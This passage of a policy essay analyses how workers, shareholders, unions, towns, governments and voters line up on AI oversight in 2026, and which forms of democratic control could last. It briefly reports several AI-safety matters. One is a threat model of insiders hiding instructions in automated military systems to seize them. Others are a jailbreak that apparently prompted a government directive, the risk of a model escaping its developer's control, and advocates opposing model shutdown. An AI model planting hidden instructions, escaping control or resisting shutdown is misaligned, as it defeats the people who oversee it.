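| Retirees with pensions | Wary | Opposed | Medium | Voters over 65 become the strongest supporters of data centers |
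| Small firms that use AI | For | Opposed, because they want several suppliers | Medium | Small-business groups fight rules that make switching suppliers easier |
| Localities hosting data centers | For where residents gain, otherwise against | Little interest beyond land, power and taxes | Medium | Places with large data center revenue vote for bans as often as places without |
| Security services | For | Split: commanders gain, ordinary officers risk their jobs | Low | Police unions accept machines that replace officers without demanding guarantees |
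| Governments without AI firms | For, if they can rely on access | Opposed to American or Chinese control, but willing to bargain | High | Most stop paying for alternatives and rely on American models |

### Staff and shareholders

AI staff with equity gain a great deal and are hard to replace, so by the rule they should side with the owners. Yet those who donated in the 2026 campaign mostly gave to the side that wants regulation. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reviewed federal filings up to June 2026 and found that five Anthropic employees had given $2.2 million to Public First, which favors regulation. That was more than twice what their chief executive gave. At OpenAI, no employee gave nearly as much as the company's president, Greg Brockman, gave to the other side, but 16 donated to Alex Bores, the candidate his money was used to attack. Zhao Li, who studies corporate politics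 at New York University, told the site that these workers have strong opinions, money and presumably job security.

A few dozen donors are too few to represent thousands of colleagues. Far more AI workers signed a July 2026 statement asking the US government to help develop ways of slowing AI down. The statement didn't call for an immediate slowdown (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*), and more than 1,200 people had signed it by the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Because Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement, signing it took little courage.

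Some employees of AI companies have opposed a military deal that could have raised the value of their own shares, because it involved power that others couldn't check. The Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let its models be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* describes how staff at those two rivals, which were reportedly negotiating for the same work, urged their employers to resist the pressure too.

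Large shareholders say less in public. They have accepted founders' control so far, buying Anthropic stock that carries almost no influence over the company. They are more likely to resist a government that takes control of AI companies. Anthropic's investors include funds from Singapore and Qatar, and in June 2026 an American order cut off foreign access to two of the company's models.

### Workers whom AI helps or replaces

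Senior professionals resemble the British graduates who gained from computers and mostly supported whichever party was in office. They will probably use AI heavily and worry about it in private, without changing how they vote.

Polls only partly support the expectation that young office workers will be the angriest group. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that nearly half of Americans aged 18 to 29 think AI does more harm than good, compared with nearly four in ten of all adults. But in a June 2026 poll of registered voters, reported in Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat*, voters under 30 had grown much more positive about AI since 2023. They were also less likely than older voters to oppose a data center nearby. Many of them use AI every day and may see it both as a help in writing job applications and as the reason employers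 don't reply.

Creative workers have both pay and property at stake because companies train models on their work, so their opposition is easier to predict than any other group's. They could still split, because a famous songwriter might license an old catalog to an AI company for a large sum, while a beginner has nothing to license and has to compete with the music the AI generates.

Building trades unions are the AI owners' most useful allies. In September 2026, unions of electricians, plumbers, ironworkers, sheet metal workers and insulators joined OpenAI, SoftBank and the investment firm Blackstone in the American Infrastructure Alliance. The alliance plans campaigns in seven states to head off moratoriums on data centers (Nichols, 2026, *AI giants, unions join forces for data center fight*). Meta has also started a training program with the building trades' unions (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta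 partners with North America's Building Trades Unions*).

Other unions are resisting. The Teamsters, who represent truck drivers, want a human "safety operator" in every self-driving truck and robotaxi, and the AFL-CIO is asking states to limit the surveillance of workers. "One loses, the other might gain," says a Cornell labor specialist in *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off* (Bomey, 2026). In Portside's *It's Time for Labor To Join the Fight Against Data Centers* (2026), the labor organizer Stephen Lerner urges unions to turn against data centers altogether.

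An appeal to solidarity probably won't sway electricians who have years of work ahead, but a better offer might. Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026) argues that public anger puts construction unions in a strong position to demand job protection and a share of profits, because the companies now need allies.

The evidence on care workers is thin. Patients may want a human carer, and the law often requires one, but governments fund much of the work, so carers' pay depends on tax revenue. Carers could end up wanting AI companies to do well and to pay heavy taxes.

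### Pensioners, small firms and towns

Retirees are the clearest exception to the rule. They have no wages to lose and many own shares, so they should lean toward the owners. Yet voters aged 65 and over were the only group in the Fox News poll that hadn't warmed to AI since 2023, and about seven in ten or more opposed a local data center. Most retirees own too little stock for a boom to change their lives. They also pay electricity bills, and they may credit a good year for their savings to "the market" rather than to AI.

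Small firms show how far using AI is from trusting its owners. Weekly users in the Fox News poll favored having data centers in their area, by a narrow majority. But of the daily users in a University of Southern California survey of 2,980 Americans, 73% said the government was doing too little to regulate AI, as Agsten and Bruine de Bruin report in *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (2026). Irene, the tax preparer in Dayton, would be in both majorities. (The surveys covered individuals, and nobody asked whether they ran a business, so this is indirect evidence.)

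Financial benefits can win residents over to data centers. In the American Infrastructure Alliance's own polling, 67% of Ohioans had an unfavorable view of data centers and 18% a favorable one, but more were favorable than unfavorable when the companies promised low electricity costs, jobs and tax revenue. That promise was hypothetical, and residents whose bills have risen may not believe a real one. Some governors have moved toward restricting data centers. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, used to champion them but halted new approvals in August 2026. Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, tightened the rules the same month.

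### Soldiers, police and foreign governments

Police officers and soldiers will like AI that finds suspects or spots drones. Their commanders gain from systems that don't refuse orders. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* warns that AI companies can't easily watch for abuse, because government contracts often forbid them from keeping the data.

Military commanders also have reason to worry. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how insiders at the companies that build an automated military could hide instructions in it and take it over. A general whose soldiers are machines depends on whoever wrote their software, and may prefer to keep some human soldiers for that reason alone.

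The June order was a warning to governments without AI firms. It came less than two weeks after Anthropic had extended access to its Mythos model to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, argue that the best strategy for countries without AI firms depends on how fast AI improves and how far the best models are ahead of cheap ones. If progress is fast and the gap is wide, Washington will have the means and motive to ration access, and a country would need to supply something the Americans can't do without.

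Few countries can control a chokepoint in the AI supply chain alone. The Netherlands makes the machines that print advanced chips and South Korea makes memory, but *Locked in*, from the British think tank IPPR, concludes that the UK is unlikely ever to control one by itself and should combine with other countries. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) likewise argues that middle powers can preserve some choice only by acting together. Such a coalition would be hard to keep intact, because Washington could offer any member early access to the next model in return for leaving.

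### How the sides change as AI improves

For most workers in 2026, AI is a helper. It may next do much of office work, as it has begun to do with freelance work. Later, combined with robots, it may do nearly all work. Each stage is less certain than the one before.

| Group | AI as helper | AI does much office work | AI and robots do nearly all work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building trades | With the owners | With the owners, though newcomers compete for jobs | Against |
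| Senior professionals | Mostly with the owners | Partners who own the firm stay; salaried staff turn against | Against, unless they own a lot |
| AI staff | With the owners, except on safety | Early staff live on their shares; recent hires lose their jobs | With the owners, if courts still protect their shares |
| Care workers | Little stake | Depend on whether the state taxes AI income | Against, except where patients insist on people |
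| Large shareholders | With the owners | With the owners, and fighting higher taxes | Split between the ruler's friends and everyone else |
| Security services | With whoever buys their equipment | Same | A few indispensable officers, or none |
| Governments without AI firms | Want access | Bargain together for it | Dependent, unless they hold a chokepoint |

The people most likely to turn against AI are those it now makes more productive. A salaried lawyer who can handle twice as many contracts with AI wants better AI, until it can do the contracts without her. Truck drivers are already close to that point, which is why a union of manual workers opposes AI while the electricians' union campaigns with OpenAI. Electricians will probably take longer to replace, because a robot that can wire an old house is harder to build than one that can drive on a highway.

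Once AI replaces office workers, electricians' bargaining position may weaken even before robots can do their work, because former clerks will train as electricians. Support for AI's owners could therefore start to fall among building trades workers while those workers still have plenty of work.

Groups that expect to lose their leverage have a reason to settle early. Suppose owners offer each electrician $10,000 a year for 20 years, but robots will be able to do the work after eight years. The offer totals $200,000, but the union can enforce only the first $80,000 by threatening to strike. The rest depends on courts and goodwill. A single payment of $100,000 per electrician into a fund that the union controls could be better. Dockers accepted a similar deal in 1960, though they still had leverage when their agreement ended.

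Mohseni finds the same problem between people and an increasingly independent AI. People who expect a worse deal later will stop the transition if they can, even when continuing could make both sides better off. A binding promise would solve this, and it is easiest to get while the weaker side can still say no.

When AI and robots do nearly all work, people's interests will depend mainly on what they own rather than on what they earn. Everyone without a large ownership stake will then have much the same interests, which should make a broad coalition easier to form, even as strikes lose their power. Large shareholders might join too, because a ruler who no longer needs taxpayers or soldiers has little need of investors either.

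### People who side with the AI systems

Some people care about AI systems themselves, not just how the systems affect their income. Among them are companion users, who talk to an AI as a friend or partner. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* found that about half of American adults used chatbots in February 2026 and roughly a quarter did so daily, but most of that use is not companionship. When OpenAI researchers sorted ChatGPT messages in 2025, about 2% concerned relationships and personal reflection, and 0.4% were games or role play. These figures leave out apps made for companionship, so they understate companion use, but companion users are probably still a small minority of adults.

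People who are attached to a model aren't necessarily loyal to its owner. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, which many users had grown fond of, then brought it back for paying customers within days after users protested. These users depend on a company that can change or delete a model they love, so they have reason to want limits on that company. Most would probably still side with it against a government that wanted to ban AI companions.

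Supporters of AI welfare think AI systems may be able to suffer, or may deserve rights. In a 2023 survey by the Sentience Institute, a research group, about one in five American adults said some AI systems were already sentient, and 38% supported legal rights for sentient AI. But 69% wanted to ban sentient AI, so many people who would protect such a system would rather nobody built one. AI welfare activists would want to limit what owners may do to their models, as animal welfare laws limit farmers. They might also oppose shutting a model down, which would put them in conflict with people who want humans to keep control.

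Very few people seem to welcome AI as humanity's successor, and the evidence for them is mostly a handful of prominent names. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of training AI by trial and reward, argued in a 2023 talk that people should prepare for succession instead of resisting it. This view has no visible voting base. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) puts that majority at 64%. Supporters of succession would matter only if they held senior jobs at AI companies, and even there they would disagree with owners who plan to stay in charge.

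### Three rival forecasts

Some people expect AI to leave most people content, as computers did. In the Fox News poll, 18% of voters used AI daily, up from 11% a year earlier. The Washington Times (2026) reports that 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats had come to see AI more positively over the past year.

But AI use and approval have diverged. Political Wire's *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society* (2026) cites an October poll in which 57% of Americans called AI bad for society. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that two thirds of Americans wanted more regulation, up six points from December 2025. Cheap goods and good tools might later win over people who care only about what they consume. Mohseni's model implies that people who also want to be able to correct an AI are harder to satisfy,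 and the polls on regulation suggest there are many of them.

Leicht forecasts a split between left and right over jobs, with Democrats against the industry. One reason is that the job losses fall on young office workers in cities, who mostly vote Democratic, so Republicans can treat the losses as the other party's problem. The 2026 results fit the partisan part of this forecast, and Democrats also had a significant advantage on AI in a September poll, according to Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*.

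They fit the part about jobs less well. Campaigns were mostly about data centers, and when Fox News asked voters how they felt about AI, only 5% mentioned jobs. Republican voters aren't friendly to the industry either. In the University of Southern California survey, 68% of them said the government does too little to regulate AI, compared with 86% of Democrats. Party does affect whom people trust to regulate AI. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found that, with a Republican in the White House, Democrats had become more likely than Republicans to doubt the government's ability to do so.

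The remaining forecast is a revolt across party lines. In the Fox News poll, 52% of voters saw Big Tech as a greater threat to the country than big government, up from 35% in 2019. Large majorities in a CBS News poll thought AI companies were promoting AI to gain power and to replace workers. This forecast best describes opinion in late 2026, but it is a weaker guide to action, because AI still ranks behind inflation for most voters, and a voter can want stricter rules without ever choosing a candidate on that basis.

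The group forecast implies that owners will try to buy off the revolt one group at a time, with construction contracts, tax revenue or cheaper electricity. That should work best on people whose complaints are about bills and land, and worst on creative workers and graduates who can't find a first job, because the owners are selling a replacement for the work they want. The American Infrastructure Alliance's campaigns in the 2027 state legislatures will be an early test. If companies in Ohio or Georgia pay for their own power lines and support for a moratorium hardly falls, the cross-party revolt is about more than data centers, and this forecast has underestimated it.

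## Which forms of democratic oversight would have lasting support?

If AI owners can win people over one group at a time, they can also stop paying a group once it has no leverage left. Democratic oversight covers the ways voters, legislatures, courts, regulators and organized workers can examine, limit or reverse decisions about AI. It will last only if its defenders still have some power after AI has taken over much of their work. The table assesses each of the main instruments.

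| Instrument | Likely defenders | Who would weaken it | Do defenders keep their leverage as AI improves? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government access to models before release | Security agencies, safety groups, labs that want predictable rules | Presidents who prefer a free hand, labs in a hurry | Agencies do, but the public does only if the rules are published law |
| State AI laws | State legislators, safety groups | Large labs, the White House | Yes, unless Congress overrides the states |
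| Local votes on data centers | Neighbors, people worried about electricity bills | Data center companies, building trades, state governments | Mostly until construction starts |
| Collective bargaining | Unions whose members are hard to replace | Employers | No, unless they turn it into property or law |
| Antitrust | Business customers, smaller labs | The largest owners | While labs need customers |
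| Public ownership and dividends | Most people who receive the money | Existing shareholders, governments short of cash | Yes, if courts protect the shares |

### What people say they want

Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, compares five national polls and gives the wording of each.

| Poll in 2026 | Question | Result | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
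| Economist/YouGov, October | Is AI "advancing too quickly or too slowly"? | 71% too quickly | 82% | 59% |
| AP-NORC, September | Is AI in the U.S. developing too fast, not fast enough, or about right? | 64% too fast | 76% | 54% |
| Quinnipiac, September | Should AI companies stop or slow down "until their safety can be evaluated", keep the current pace, or move faster? | 77% stop or slow down | Not published | Not published |
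| CBS News/YouGov, September | Should AI companies stop, slow down, keep the current pace or speed up? | 55% stop or slow down | 68% | 41% |
| Fox News, January | Is the use of AI moving too quickly, too slowly, or at about the right pace? | 59% too quickly | 64% | 54% |

The Quinnipiac and CBS polls took place about a week apart, and much of the 22-point gap between them probably comes from the wording. Quinnipiac gave people a reason to stop, and 30% chose to, compared with 12% in the CBS poll, which gave no reason. *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026), from the progressive news site Common Dreams, reports a poll in which 68% favored a bill that would pause AI development and ban superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) describes another poll, in which just over half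 of voters opposed companies building superintelligence.

None of these questions asked who should decide. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) describes a poll that did, in which voters of both parties preferred the American public to Silicon Valley billionaires. Few people would pick the billionaires, though, so the result doesn't show whether voters want a regulator, a referendum or a court. Alex Bores's new organization commissioned the poll, and the same 1,502 voters ranked AI last of 13 issues. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that eight in ten people in the AP-NORC poll wanted AI kept under human control, but that respondents had little confidence in either party to manage it.

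Support for oversight is therefore widespread but weak. Railroad regulation had the same problem. When farmers and shippers lost interest, the regulator turned to the railroads for support. A form of oversight is more likely to last if it also has a few defenders who benefit from it every year.

### Government access before release

President Trump's order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), invites developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their hacking ability. The order also rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement."

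Ten days later the Commerce Department issued its directive on foreign users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for all customers, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The directive was apparently prompted by a report from Amazon about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the decision arbitrary because it was made without formal testing or an agreed threshold. Two weeks after the directive, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. It got approval for a general release in July.

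The White House then settled the framework with the leading companies in August and declined to publish it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, quotes critics with opposing views on regulation. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter rules, objected that only tech companies know what is in the framework. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, called it a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime." According to Conner, it was still unclear in October which models the framework covered and whether companies could share them with allied governments.

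In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Conner describes how an administration could abuse secret rules by naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election, giving it the newest models early and denying the Democrats the same access. He concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. He wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on a model, but with public disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override.

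The security agencies will want access to new models whatever voters think, so some form of review is likely to survive. Published criteria and a right of appeal are less secure, because the next president can rewrite any executive order that establishes them. Both parties could support these limits on review, because each will sometimes be out of power.

The review may also start too late. The America First Policy Institute estimates that in early 2026 the labs' undisclosed models were about two months ahead of public ones. Under the framework, companies submit models that are nearly ready for launch, so a lab could use one internally for weeks before officials see it.

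### State laws and the bills that would replace them

California, New York and Illinois regulate frontier AI through SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, without waiting for Congress. State legislators' leverage doesn't depend on labor being scarce, so it should outlast the unions'. But Congress can preempt, or override, all three laws with a single statute.

The White House had already ordered the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state AI laws as targets, according to Jenner & Block's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*. OpenAI proposed copying the three state laws into federal law and then barring states from going further, an approach it calls "reverse federalism" (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026). The plan would keep today's protections, but only Congress could strengthen them.

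Anthropic's version became public on October 16, when Politico published a confidential draft that the company had been showing to lawmakers. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Under those criteria, officials couldn't block a model for being used to rig an election.

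Under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block a model, and the court would decide without deferring to the department or to outside evaluators. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, compares the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill from July. Both would require outside evaluators and override state laws on frontier AI, but under Anthropic's draft evaluators could certify themselves, Commerce could never set standards for them, and states couldn't suspend a model over catastrophic risk. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted that the judge would have to weigh the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of leaving it on sale. Hashim credits the draft with better provisions than FRONTIER on security and on AI that automates AI research.

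Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the draft bill's wording on preemption was "not precise enough" and would change. He also said the draft put the company's published proposals into legislative language and left out some things it wants in law (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

The requirement to go to court has a justification beyond self-interest. Conner wants judicial review because four months earlier an official had shut down Anthropic's best models without having to prove anything to a judge. But a court case could take longer than an emergency allows. To guard against both dangerous models and a vindictive president, a law could let officials block a model at once and require them to justify the block to a judge within, say, ten days.

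### Do rules entrench the largest firms?

Compliance costs fall hardest on small companies. If an outside review costs $5 million a year, a lab with $50 billion in revenue spends 0.01% of it on the review, and a startup with $10 million spends half of its revenue. According to Nolan, smaller and open-source labs fear that customers will prefer "government-approved" closed models. Large labs also have more influence over how officials write the rules, and only a handful of companies were present when the White House presented its framework.

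Evaluators could be captured too. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicts that unlicensed auditors will compete to offer the cheapest and least burdensome checks. Before 2008, banks similarly paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top grades to many that later failed.

However, five companies came to own most of the world's AI compute while the United States had no federal licensing law for AI, so regulation can't explain most of the concentration. Without public rules, the largest firms still deal with the government, but in private. Just Security advises looking more at how the June order empowers industry and the White House together than at how it restricts companies.

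The second case seems stronger, because concentration has already happened without rules, while regulatory capture is still a prediction. Lawmakers can also reduce the risk of capture. California's SB 53 places its heaviest duties only on developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and a regulator could assign auditors to labs instead of letting labs choose them. The railroads took about three decades to win over their regulator, which suggests voters would have some time to notice capture.

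### Two lawsuits that pull in opposite directions

Antitrust law has unusually reliable defenders because business customers want a choice of suppliers, and American law lets private parties sue without waiting for the government. But private parties can also use it against efforts to slow AI down. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, according to the Associated Press. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that labs could discuss safety. In November, most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

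On November 12, the consumer group Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models, Claims Journal reports. Their case relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and on the companies' own warnings about the dangers.

If both suits succeeded, companies could be liable for agreeing to slow down and also for not slowing down. Judges applying general consumer law are also poorly placed to set the pace of a whole industry. A statute that let labs coordinate on safety tests, but not on prices or customers, would serve both safety groups and business customers. Customers will keep their influence as long as AI owners earn money by selling to them. A lab that runs its own bank or tax service has less need for customers such as banks or Irene, the tax preparer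 in Dayton.

### The argument from China

Trump responded to calls for a slowdown by saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". In May, he pulled an earlier draft of the order hours before he was due to sign it because officials worried about slowing American firms in the race with China, according to another article in Just Security. RANE, a risk-intelligence firm, warns in *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) that limits on releasing and exporting models could let Chinese rivals win. Third Way, a center-left think tank, makes the same argument about punitive oversight in *What Are Frontier AI Models*.

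The argument is strongest against long delays. If Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are only a few months behind, a 30-day wait uses up a noticeable part of the lead. The framework also appears to exclude those models, so it delays American labs but not the rivals that Washington worries about.

Competition with China is a much weaker argument against publishing the criteria, letting a company appeal, or giving the public a share of profits, because none of these slows a model down. The June directive probably helped Chinese labs more than a published law would have, because foreign customers learned that they could lose an American model overnight. Invoking national security also changes who decides. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from a British defense think tank, argues that decisions about who may use these models are quietly moving out of open politics.

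### Towns and unions

A town's leverage is greatest before construction. Voters limited or opposed data centers nearly everywhere the question was on the ballot in 2026, but a county that has allowed one soon depends on the tax revenue. State governments can also override local zoning. More demand for compute will mean more sites to bargain over, at least until companies have built enough, and towns could keep some leverage by issuing permits that must be renewed every ten years. Even so, controlling the land gives a town no say in what the models do.

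Unions lose leverage when AI can do their members' jobs, and many of the most exposed workers never had a union. An essay in The New Republic argues that AI eliminates jobs before the people in them see themselves as a group with common interests. Displaced analysts lack the shared workplace and opponent that steelworkers had. The essay overstates American weakness by calling U.S. union membership the lowest in the developed world, since membership is about as low in France. Yet union contracts cover nearly all French employees, because the government extends them to firms whose workers never joined.

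Laws like that protect workers who couldn't win a strike, but the protection can still depend on headcount. In Germany, workers elect half the supervisory board of a company with more than 2,000 employees, and a third if it has more than 500. A company that cut its workforce to 400 through automation would owe them no seats. Unions that expect such losses have reason to bargain now for something their members can own, as the dockers did with their fund.

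### Promises that owners may not need to keep

Owners who offer to share AI's gains later may be sincere, but they could change their minds once they no longer need anyone's consent. Acemoglu and Robinson use the same problem to explain why rulers extended the vote.

Suppose unrest threatens a ruling elite in one year out of five. The elite can pay each worker $5,000 to stay calm in a year of unrest, but it pays nothing in other years. During unrest, a worker can expect $5,000 that year and an average of $1,000 in each of the next nine, or $14,000 over ten years. If a revolution would bring each worker $2,000 a year, or $20,000 over the same period, workers will reject the payment, even though $5,000 is more than a revolution would bring them in any one year. They will accept the vote, because it lets them tax the elite in years without unrest.

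If unrest threatened every second year, the same payments would be worth $27,500 and workers would accept them. Acemoglu and Robinson use this reasoning to explain why Germany, which had a strong socialist movement, built a welfare state before it became a full democracy. AI would have the opposite effect. If strikes and riots become less threatening, each promise is worth less and elites have less reason to offer anything permanent.

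OpenAI has already revised one such promise. In 2019 it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their money and promised anything beyond that to its nonprofit parent. In 2025 it removed the caps and gave the nonprofit a stake of about 26%. The stake may be worth more or less than the old promise, but the nonprofit now owns it, and the company can't cancel it as easily as a rule about distant profits.

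This is a reason to fix rules and ownership stakes early. Early rules can be repealed too, and a ruler who could ignore every court could also ignore a record of who owns shares. Fixing them early still helps, because taking away something people already have is more noticeable than never delivering it.

### The case for waiting

The evidence for drastic measures is weak so far, because AI has put few people out of work and researchers disagree about which jobs it threatens. Early rules can also rely on the wrong measure. Most laws define a frontier model by the computing used to train it, as Third Way notes, so a small but dangerous model could fall outside them. A columnist at Semafor compares AI testing with the airplanes of the 1920s and suspects the government's secret rulebook contains little worth hiding yet.

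Lazar and Pascal, in *AGI and Democracy*, reply that the public may miss its chance to shape AI if it doesn't act now. The two positions conflict less if lawmakers treat technical standards differently from rights. Nobody knows what a good safety test will look like in 2030, so an agency should be able to change the tests. The rights to see the rules, to appeal and to own a share don't depend on forecasts about jobs.

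Accepting an expiry date on an oversight law as a compromise favors whoever is gaining power. If the law lapses in 2032, its supporters have to win again with less leverage, whereas a law with no expiry date stays in force unless the owners get Congress to change it.

### Dividends: independence or a payoff?

Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed moving half the stock of the largest AI companies into a public fund that would pay every American a dividend. Stanciuc (2026), in *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*, reports that 69% of respondents supported the idea in a July survey. Cawley (2026), in *More and more US employees back forcing AI companies to transfer half*, says that what appears to be the same survey polled employees, which would leave out retirees.

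The payments would be small at first. Half of Anthropic was worth about $875 billion after its first day of trading. If a fund paid out 4% of that each year to 340 million people, each would get about $100 a year. Adding half of Microsoft and half of Nvidia would raise the payment to roughly $540, which is too little to let anyone quit a bad job. The fund would be valuable as insurance, because its stake would grow if AI replaced workers and made its owners rich. It would also need shares in companies that don't exist yet, in case one of them overtakes today's leaders.

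Alaska has run a smaller version since 1982, paying residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil money. Voters strongly support it, and in 1999 more than four in five rejected a plan to spend some of the fund's earnings on state government. But in 2016 the governor cut that year's payment by about half, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. The state constitution protects the fund's principal, but the dividend depends on lawmakers' yearly decisions.

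A dividend can also make people less willing to challenge AI's owners. Someone whose check rises with AI profits has a reason to oppose any safety rule that lowers those profits. That motive would be weaker if the dividend came from a fund that owned the whole stock market, or if it were large enough that people could afford to strike or anger an employer.

Control matters as much as income. The holders of half of Anthropic's stock could still lose most votes to the founders' single share. If a law gave the fund real voting power, whoever appointed its managers would control several rival AI companies, removing the competition that makes abuse harder. *The New Republic* holds up Norway's oil fund as a model, but Norway pays the money into the government's budget rather than to individuals, and it limits the fund to 10% of the votes in any company.

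Individual share accounts avoid a single powerful manager, but a few buyers can acquire the shares. In 1992 Russia gave its citizens vouchers to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people who needed cash sold theirs cheaply, and insiders ended up with much of the country's industry. Accounts that people can't sell, with votes they cast themselves, would be harder to buy up. A president who disliked how the holders voted would also find them harder to punish than people waiting for a government check.
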